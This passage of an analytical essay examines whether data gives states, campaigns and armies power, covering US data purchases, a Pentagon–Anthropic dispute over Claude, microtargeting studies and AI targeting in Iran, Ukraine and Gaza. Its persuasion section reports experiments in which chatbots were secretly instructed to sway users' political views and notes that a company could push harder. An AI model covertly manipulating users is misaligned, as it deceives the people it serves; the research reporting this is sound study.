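Records of movement are much less useful for learning why people are angry. They might show that 500 people visited a lawyer's office, but not that a new property tax was about to ruin them. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument therefore gives more reason to expect bad policies than to expect that the police will fail to find the government's opponents. A government could be very good at arresting organisers and still cause so much anger that new ones keep appearing.

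Xu accepts that repression can make people hide their views, and suggests that governments can reduce this effect by keeping most repression quiet. But repression that nobody hears about can't deter anyone. A government may try to deter opposition while keeping people willing to share their views by publicising a few arrests and hiding the rest, though rumours could stop this from working.

Xu's own data may show people adapting. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. The police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, which would be a success for the government, or the rest may have learned to avoid the cameras, which would be a failure. These explanations can't be distinguished using these data.

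### What American agencies can buy

The United States has independent courts and competitive elections, but its agencies can get detailed records on most of the population. The main legal limit is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches. The police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to believe that the search will find such evidence.

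For decades, courts held that this protection didn't cover information people had given to a company, such as the numbers they dialled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone locations, ruling that the police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of records showing which masts a phone had connected to. It reasoned that people can't really choose whether to share this information, because they can hardly live without a phone.

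Supreme Court of the United States' *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the exception to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police got a "geofence" warrant, which asks for every phone in a certain area instead of one suspect's records. Google responded in three steps:

1. It gave the police nameless location records for the phones within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after.
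2. The police shortened the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including outside the area.
3. The police shortened the list again, and Google gave them three names. One was Okello Chatrie.

Google's records were more revealing than the phone company's in *Carpenter*. They located a phone to within about 20 metres, an average of 720 times a day, and could show which floor it was on. The court ruled six to three in June 2026 that getting even a few hours of these records is a search. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed, writing that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The majority left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

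Both cases were about records that the police had demanded. Federal agencies say that they need no warrant for commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy from brokers. For example, an agency that wants to know which phones were at a political rally needs a judge's approval to demand the records from a phone company. But the agency believes it can buy similar records, collected by a weather app, from a broker without that approval.

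Just Security cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by 100 billion records a day. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop government agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never voted on it, and similar bills are still pending.

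*Chatrie* may help people challenge the purchases in court. The majority wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", and using a weather app is an ordinary thing to do. But a company that sells its records does so voluntarily, and the court hasn't decided whether that matters.

### What the government knows about its own purchases

In January 2022, advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies, completed a report on commercially available information. The office released part of it in June 2023. According to Chin (2023), the report found that the data "clearly provides intelligence value" but could also help someone blackmail or harass people. It also found that the agencies didn't know how much data they were buying, what types it included or what they were doing with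 it (Baumohl 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*).

An agency that doesn't know what data it owns can't be using it very well, so the purchases may not have given anyone much power at the time. The Army similarly made poor use of its files on protesters. But the agencies have since tried to become better organised. *Hell No* (Guariglia, 2025) reports that in 2025 the ODNI was planning a central online marketplace where agencies could browse and buy personal data.

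US intelligence agencies have also accepted some rules. A 2024 framework requires them to give extra protection to the sensitive data they buy, though Just Security objects that each agency decides for itself what counts as sensitive. In September 2026, the ODNI published its first report on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and how they use it. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that law-enforcement agencies still disclose far less.

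The government is also combining data it already holds. In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, saying this would help them find fraud and waste. The next month, the tax authority agreed to let immigration officers request the addresses of certain people they wanted to deport. Many people had given the tax authority their addresses because they believed it wouldn't share them.

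Combining these records makes people easier to find, whatever the records were originally collected for. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that central databases give officials easy access to information that was previously kept in separate systems.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about what the military could do with purchased data. Anthropic's model, Claude, was running on classified military systems under a contract that banned its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the contract to allow any lawful use instead.

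Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a *New York Times* report that the government specifically wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic refused and the talks collapsed. The disagreement may have been narrower than it sounds, since Scott also cites a *New Yorker* report suggesting that Anthropic was willing to let Claude analyse messages collected under Section 702, including those of Americans who had communicated with foreign targets.

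The Pentagon says no extra restriction is necessary because the law and its own policies already ban mass surveillance of Americans. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department had enough policy on AI and that the dispute was more about "personalities and politics" (Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*). Another argument for the government's side is that elected officials, rather than a private company, should decide how the military uses its tools.

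Critics reply that the answer depends on what counts as surveillance, and Just Security argues that the government's definition leaves out purchased data. If so, the Pentagon could use AI to analyze purchased records of millions of Americans' movements and still truthfully say that it doesn't conduct mass surveillance as it defines the term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said that the law had not caught up with AI. Neither side's argument shows that the Pentagon has done this, since the reports are about what it wanted permission to do.

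After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuit is about how the government treated a supplier, so it is unlikely to resolve whether agencies may use AI on the data they buy.

Anthropic's refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon could do. In May 2026, the department announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but Axios reported that the deal doesn't explicitly ban analyzing purchased data. A single company can't do much to restrain a government that already has the records when several companies sell good models.

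### What data adds to a state's power

A government's data advantage over its own citizens is much more secure than one company's advantage over another. Protesters can film the police, but they can't collect the phone records of every officer or buy a national ID database. The government's records also stay current, because people keep using phones and crossing checkpoints. Countries differ most on the last of the four conditions, whether the government can act on what it learns.

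China's police could already detain people without much interference from courts or newspapers. Data helped them choose whom to detain and perhaps prevented some local protests. These studies give no evidence that data turned a weak government into a strong one, and soldiers who refuse orders are a bigger problem for a government than not knowing who its opponents are.

American agencies may have better data than China's police had when the Golden Shield began, but they face judges, journalists and elections. The Army's monitoring of protesters seems to have stopped soon after the press exposed it. Data could weaken these limits by reducing the number of officials who have to cooperate. A programme that needs 20 analysts and a language model might be easier to keep secret than one that needs thousands of analysts. But detaining people still takes cells, as well as officers and courts willing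 to cooperate.

Data can also outlast the government that collected it. Chatham House warns that a new regime could remove privacy controls and misuse records that its predecessor had handled carefully. Existing records could also be used against people if a new law banned something they had done legally, such as having an abortion.

Not keeping the records in one place may be the most reliable protection. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, it moved people's location histories from its own servers to their phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants for this data. The police can still try to search a particular suspect's phone, but they can't ask Google which of its users were near a protest. However, brokers still sell location data from other apps.

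## Does data on voters help change how they vote?

Political campaigns also buy personal data from brokers, which they can use to send different messages to different voters, a practice called microtargeting. This gives a campaign extra power only if tailored messages work better than one good message sent to everybody.

### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known company to try this was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American elections. In 2014, its parent company agreed to buy data from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University whose Facebook app included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan compared quiz answers with the pages people had "liked", which let him guess the personalities of friends who hadn't taken the quiz. Cambridge Analytica received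 data on about 30 million American voters.

It matched this data to voter lists and consumer files it had bought from brokers. It claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), searched the company's computers and thought this might be an exaggeration. The main files the ICO lists add up to about 4,100 items for a person who appeared in all of them, and the Facebook data covered only 30 million people.

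The company used ordinary methods. Its staff downloaded free, widely used data science software, tried several standard models and kept the most accurate. The ICO thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. In internal messages, some employees doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

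The regulator investigated how Cambridge Analytica handled data. It didn't test whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, and it couldn't establish which campaigns had used Kogan's data. Its findings are a good reason to distrust the company's boasts, but microtargeting might still work for someone with better data or a better model.

### What a tailored message gains

Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different messages. Suppose half the voters in a town care most about taxes and half about hospitals. A message on the subject a voter cares about most moves their opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and a message on the other subject moves it by 4. Sending everyone the same message would then move opinion by 5 points on average, while matching the message to each voter would move it by 6, so personal data accounts for only 1 point of the tailored messages' effect.

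If the right message beats the wrong one by $d$ points, and the campaign guesses correctly for a share $q$ of voters, the gain from tailoring is

$$\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)d.$$

When $q$ is 0.7, the gain in this example falls from 1 point to 0.4, and a campaign that guesses no better than a coin toss gains nothing.

Ben Tappin and colleagues measured this gain in a study published in 2023. They showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), then trained a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then compared the model's choices with the single best advertisement in a second round of over 5,000 people. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing by one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective. Using several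 traits was no better than using one, and the gain differed a lot between the two policies. So targeting can work well, but a campaign may need only one fact about each voter, such as party, which can be guessed from fewer than 5,000 data points.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues, some of them tailored using up to nine facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Each extra fact added about 0.1 points, which could also be chance. They suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of each group. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that this result doesn't prove AI can't personalise well.

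Messages tailored to the wrong facts moved opinions by only 3.1 points, about half as much as untailored ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly found that wrongly personalised charity appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies. Correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in only one of the studies. If a campaign's data on people's personalities is full of bad guesses, using it could therefore make messages less persuasive than leaving them untailored.

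Some studies are more favourable to microtargeting. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky matched advertisements to people's personalities and estimated that this would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. However, they measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether the advertisements changed their minds. A study by Salvi and colleagues is often cited because GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of persuading someone by 81%. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the comparison was with human persuaders who had no such information, so the 81% combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4.

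### Better models matter more than personal data

The largest test compared personal data with other ways of making a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. An average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Personal data added 0.43 points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point.

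| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect on opinions, in points |
|---|---|
| Give it personal data about the user | 0.4 |
| Use ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.6 |
| Tell it to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Have a second model pick its most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Use a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

(These gains come from separate comparisons, so they can't simply be added together.)

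A small open-weight model became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when a second model picked its most persuasive reply. This method needs data, but not a file on each voter. The second model learned from about 56,000 conversations in which people had given their opinions before and after. A big platform has far more conversations, but it seldom finds out whether they changed anyone's mind. David Rand, who worked on this study and Tappin's, told MIT News that Facebook can see whether somebody bought a product, but that reliable information on how people vote is much harder to get. A rival could also pay people to have 56,000 conversations, as the researchers did.

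In this experiment, the chatbot knew at most the user's opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. A company with years of somebody's private messages knows much more, and might find an argument that the chatbot missed. But people tend to state their objections during a conversation, so any chatbot can learn some of what it needs without collecting data on them beforehand.

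The choice of model also affects how persuasive campaign messages are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Beating the professionals

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The researchers also gave people £1 to keep or donate to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

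The AI seems to have won by giving more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims predicted the effect on opinions very well, whether or not the claims were true.

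Most of the AI's effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before an election, or keep talking to them.

These experiments also measured opinions on policies, and people may change their minds about candidates less easily. PsyPost reports that in another study, a six-minute chat moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is still a larger effect than campaign video advertisements usually have.

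### Getting people to listen

Everybody in these studies had agreed to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes instead, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly told some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other people used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

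The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500-a-month basic income by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change could be due to chance, though a more precise three-question measure found a small effect.

The covert chatbot rarely got an opportunity. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject at all. This was despite the researchers picking a topic that fits easily into conversations about work and money, and adding features to encourage such conversations. Even among people whose chatbot did argue its side, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.)

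Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild, so a company that pushed harder could probably get an effect larger than 1 point, but it would also be easier to catch and might lose customers.

Control of a capable model and of people's attention therefore seems to matter more than a file on each voter. A company with a popular chatbot has the model and a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could also influence an election by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to the model. But people who use a chatbot for recipes and help with spreadsheets aren't paying attention to politics when they use it. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections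 or voting.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments. We would expect this if the main obstacle is getting voters' attention, although a one-point shift in opinion caused by a campaign would be very hard to detect.

### Choosing whom to contact

The experiments randomly assign people to messages, so they can't measure the value of choosing the right people to talk to. Suppose a town has 100,000 voters, of whom 10,000 are undecided, and a campaign can have 5,000 conversations. Each conversation with an undecided voter has a 10% chance of winning their vote, and conversations with other voters have no effect. If the campaign picks people at random, it reaches about 500 undecided voters and wins about 50 votes. If it picks people from a list on which 40% are undecided, it reaches about 2,000 undecided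 voters and wins about 200 votes.

Tailoring the conversations would help far less. It would add 0.43 points to 9.4, an improvement of about 5%, which would turn the 50 votes into 52 or 53.

Data is even more useful for turning out supporters. Suppose the town is evenly split and a reminder to vote raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If the campaign reminds everybody, each side gets 500 more votes and neither gains an advantage. If it reminds only its own 50,000 supporters, it gains 500 votes. If it reminds 50,000 people and 80% of them are its supporters, it gets 400 more votes and its opponent gets 100, a net gain of 300. So however well reminders work, they don't help the campaign here unless it has some idea of who supports whom.

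According to the ICO, Cambridge Analytica's files included scores for how often people voted and whether they were likely to be Republicans or Democrats. The company also commissioned software to help campaigns organise canvassing at the door, by phone and by email. The voting and party scores may well have been more useful than the personality profiles that made the company famous.

But rivals can often get much the same lists. Cambridge Analytica bought its voter files from companies that sell them. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a Dutch foundation that combined polls with municipal data to work out where parties' supporters lived. More than 70 parties hired the foundation, so it can't have given any of them much advantage over the others.

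A campaign also needs to know which voters to target. In a simulation in *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018), campaigns do well by targeting voters who already like the candidate. *Political influence through microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir) finds that targeting groups that favour the opponent can be best, which would help explain negative campaigning. A campaign could use the same list of voters for either strategy, but would waste it by choosing the wrong one.

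AI may make a good voter list less valuable by making conversations with voters cheap. A campaign that can afford to message all 100,000 voters has less reason to pick 5,000 of them. It would still need a list for its reminders to vote, because reminding the other side's supporters would help the other side.

### Blackmail

Blackmail is a poor way to win an election, because the ballot is secret and the blackmailer can't check how anyone voted. But legislators' votes are usually public, and blackmail can matter there even if it works on only one person. If a government has a majority of one in parliament, someone with phone location data that reveals a member's affair could decide whether a law passes.

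A chatbot, however persuasive, can't replace the compromising record a blackmailer needs, so the small gains from personalisation don't measure the danger of blackmail. That danger is also hard to measure directly, because both the blackmailer and the victim want to keep the blackmail secret.

A blackmailer can easily lose this power, though. The victim can go to the police or admit to the affair. And if several organisations have bought the same phone location data, any of them can publish the secret, and then nobody can use it as a threat.

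## Do location and satellite data decide wars?

Armies also use phone locations, satellite pictures and drone video to find targets. Whether this wins wars depends partly on how quickly they act on the data, because many of the most valuable targets can move.

### From spotting a target to hitting it

Soldiers call the steps between spotting a target and hitting it the kill chain. Suppose an army is looking for a lorry that carries and fires ballistic missiles:

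1. A radar satellite passes over a forest road and records a bright shape.
2. An analyst or an AI model identifies the shape as a missile launcher rather than a timber lorry.
3. The army works out its exact position.
4. A commander decides whether to attack and with what, after checking what else is nearby.
5. An aircraft or missile travels to the target and strikes it.

AI mostly shortens the middle three steps. It can label thousands of images at once, match them with other records and rank the available weapons. The flight time of a missile that has already been launched stays the same.

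If the launcher drives at speed $v$, then after a time $t$ it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

A launcher travelling at 30 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 km² within 20 minutes of being seen, compared with about 3 km² within 2 minutes. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier in both cases. An archive of a launcher's past movements could reveal the roads and hiding places it uses most, but even ten years of records can't replace a recent sighting.

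The launcher can also keep moving until the weapon arrives. Suppose the image is 2 minutes old when it reaches headquarters, the decision takes 20 minutes and the missile's flight takes 10. The launcher has then had 32 minutes to move, and the circle covers 804 km². If AI cuts the decision to 3 minutes, the circle shrinks to 177 km². Even then, the army needs a weapon that can change course in flight or a drone already overhead.

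### Counting trucks in Laos

The US Air Force built an early automated version of this chain during the Vietnam War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how aircraft and special forces planted about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads in Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Most of the sensors picked up engine noise, voices or ground vibrations. Circling aircraft relayed the sensors' signals to a centre in Thailand. Two of the most powerful computers then available helped analysts there work out where a convoy was heading, and strike aircraft could reach that spot in five minutes.

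The Air Force reported that it had destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the 1968–69 dry season, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. The last figure was far higher than the number of trucks the American embassy thought were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75%, which would reduce the 20,000 to 5,000.

That discount was arbitrary, though, and the Air Force historian Eduard Mark later defended the claims. He found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies. If Mark is right, the bombing was more accurate than the critics thought, but the allies were replacing the trucks about as fast as the Air Force hit them. It's unclear how many of these trucks the sensors found, because the most effective aircraft, the AC-130 gunship, located most of its own targets.

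North Vietnamese soldiers also learned to fool the system. They hung buckets of urine in trees to confuse sensors that detected people by smell, and drove animals along the trail to cause false alarms. They built a mile or two of new road a day, some of it on routes that had no sensors. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected, and three years later North Vietnam won the war.

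### Project Maven and the war in Iran

By the 2010s, the American military was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI review some of it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

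Palantir's Maven Smart System now puts the results on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources of data. AI models draw a box around each possible target. A user picks one, compares the time, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, and orders the strike. People previously had to move this information between eight or nine systems. Maven also lets analysts ask Anthropic's Claude about what the other models have found.

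In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is strong evidence that AI saves labour, although an exercise is easier than a war.

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. By 9 April, American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. Senior officials said that Maven had identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

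A count of targets, like the truck counts in Laos, measures effort better than success. The figure of 13,000 doesn't show how many strikes hit what the planners thought they were hitting, or how much the losses mattered to Iran.

There is even less public evidence about Venezuela. CSIS mentions reports that the Pentagon used Claude, through a Palantir system, in the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. CSIS doesn't explain what Claude did, so we can't tell whether the raid would have worked without it.

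### The school in Minab

Records of fixed sites such as buildings also go out of date. On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base since about 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

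The United States therefore had the right information but failed to use it. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its planned replacement is years late.

People disagree about how much the AI was to blame. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree with Palantir. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,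 report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts about old intelligence and that officers ignored them for "expediency".

These accounts conflict on what the software could do, and the Pentagon hasn't published its own investigation. But both Bloomberg's sources and CNN's suggest that haste contributed. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, while Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. In Minab, Maven helped a record that was about nine years out of date reach commanders faster, although CSIS writes that it can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

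AI might also have prevented the mistake if someone had used it to compare the target list with recent images and public maps. Palantir has since added a feature that checks targets for inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some.

A 2019 strike in Syria may have gone wrong at an earlier step, identification. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven's software spotted a vehicle that soldiers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. American helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software found the vehicle but nobody correctly identified the people in it. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. But the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven,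 so its effect is hard to isolate.

### Ukraine's Delta system

Ukraine has connected more of the chain from sensors to weapons than the United States has. Its Delta software combines drone video, intercepted radio messages and satellite images on a map that every nearby unit can see. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate that Delta connects every drone, sensor and weapon in one network and that the American equivalent does not.

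One Ukrainian officer said that firing the first artillery rounds at a Russian position used to take at least 20 minutes after it was reported, and now takes three to five (Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*). Cutting the delay from 20 minutes to 4 makes the area to search 25 times smaller, whatever the target's speed.

Delta may have made the most difference in early 2022, when Russian columns were advancing on Kyiv. Its developers used reports from many sources, including people who saw tanks pass their homes, to find weak points in the advance. Ukrainian troops struck those points within days, and the Russians pulled back. This account comes mainly from Yaroslav Honchar, one of Delta's founders, who has an interest in crediting the system. But the Russians did retreat, and their long columns on known roads were good targets for an army with fresh information.

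The war has since slowed. Méheut and Konovalova report that Delta has helped bring Russian advances almost to a standstill, but Ukraine has not driven Russia out. They also watched Ukrainian troops use Delta against a single Russian soldier running along a line of trees. Three attack drones took off, the first one missed, and the duty officer passed the soldier's position to two more units. Delta found the soldier in moments, but killing him could still use up several drones. Russia is developing its own version of Delta.

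Ukraine's video is also valuable for training AI. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with labelled images of Russian tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, mostly from Delta. A system trained on this data examines more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets. The 70% figure comes from the defence ministry, which doesn't say how often the system raises false alarms.

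Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that nobody else in the world has data like Ukraine's combat footage (Euromaidan Press, *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026). A country at peace would certainly struggle to collect similar data. Russia can't copy the Ukrainian footage, but it has been fighting the same war and can film Ukrainian tanks from its own drones.

Ukraine can share this advantage without losing it, because others can use the data without using it up. In March 2026 it opened its footage to allied governments and companies. Developers send their code to a secure platform to train models there, but they can't take the footage away (UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*). Britain signed an agreement in August that gives it access, according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026).

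The size of the collection is less certain. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts it at more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added every day. But Reuters reported two million hours in 2024 for an archive run by a Ukrainian non-profit, so Ritters's figure may be old. Some of the footage will also lose value as Russian forces change their vehicles and camouflage.

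### Lavender and the cost of errors

In Gaza, the Israeli military was looking for people rather than vehicles. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that an AI system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's anonymous sources said that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all the names in about 206 hours. Other software alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home, so that it could bomb him there.

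The sources said Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Ynet, this figure came from checking a random sample of its predictions. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is less than 0.2% of Gaza's population of roughly 2.2 million, and few tests for something this rare would do better. But an error rate that sounds tolerable for choosing whom to investigate can be terrible for choosing whom to kill. The 3,700 figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

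The Israeli army, the IDF, denies most of this. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must check each target independently. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because software that combines many records into a ranking of suspects could be called a database. But the two accounts clearly differ on how carefully people checked the results.

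RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the army's systems, but that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

A long list of targets also didn't finish the war quickly. Hamas was still armed when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

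### How useful is civilian data to an army?

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that China's huge stores of consumer data probably aren't good material for training military AI. Military AI needs data from the setting where it will operate, and models trained on commercial data usually transfer badly. For example, an unmanned tank trained on a million hours of city driving would learn little about crossing a field full of shell craters. CSET thinks the country that first has clean, labelled data for a particular military task gains more than the country with the most raw data. Ukraine's labelled images fit this view well.

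Large language models are a partial exception. Claude learned mostly from general material, yet it has become part of Maven. According to CSIS, an anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. Robots may be another exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks Google's AI has an advantage in robotics because of YouTube and its Nest home cameras. But neither exception gives much advantage to a country whose data is mainly shopping and payment records.

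CSET's finding is about data for training AI, but civilian data can be much more valuable in military operations. A commercial satellite image and an online map both showed that the building in Minab was a school. People near Kyiv reported tanks from their homes, and enemies can buy soldiers' phone locations from brokers. To be useful in an operation, such records only need to cover the right place at the right time.

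### Finding every nuclear weapon

Location data could be decisive against nuclear forces. A country that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once could then threaten the rival without fearing retaliation. Governments guard against this by keeping a second-strike capability, which means that enough of their weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. They put some missiles in concrete silos and hide others on submarines or mobile launchers.

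Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that hardened silos and concealment are both failing to protect nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles can destroy silos, and better sensors make it harder to hide. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, software can search their images for launchers, and unmanned submarines can look for manned ones. They conclude that governments can no longer assume hidden weapons are safe and should be more careful about reducing their arsenals.

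Mobile launchers are the most plausible target. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that they are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. *AI and ISR*, an article on AI and military surveillance, suggests that a moderate number of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where launchers are likely to hide.

A launcher can get away during even a short gap in coverage. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample research proposal, objects that writers on this subject have played down regular gaps of tens of minutes. After a 20-minute gap, the launcher could again be anywhere in a circle of 314 km², and there might be several such gaps in a day.

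Even perfect tracking of a mobile missile launcher up to the moment an attacker fires may not be enough to destroy it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which gives the launcher time to drive 15 km. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover everywhere that one launcher could have gone. The attacker could use far fewer warheads by firing from closer range or updating the missile's course in flight.

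The attacker also has to find and destroy every launcher within minutes, before the remaining ones can fire. Suppose its chance of success is the same for each launcher, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

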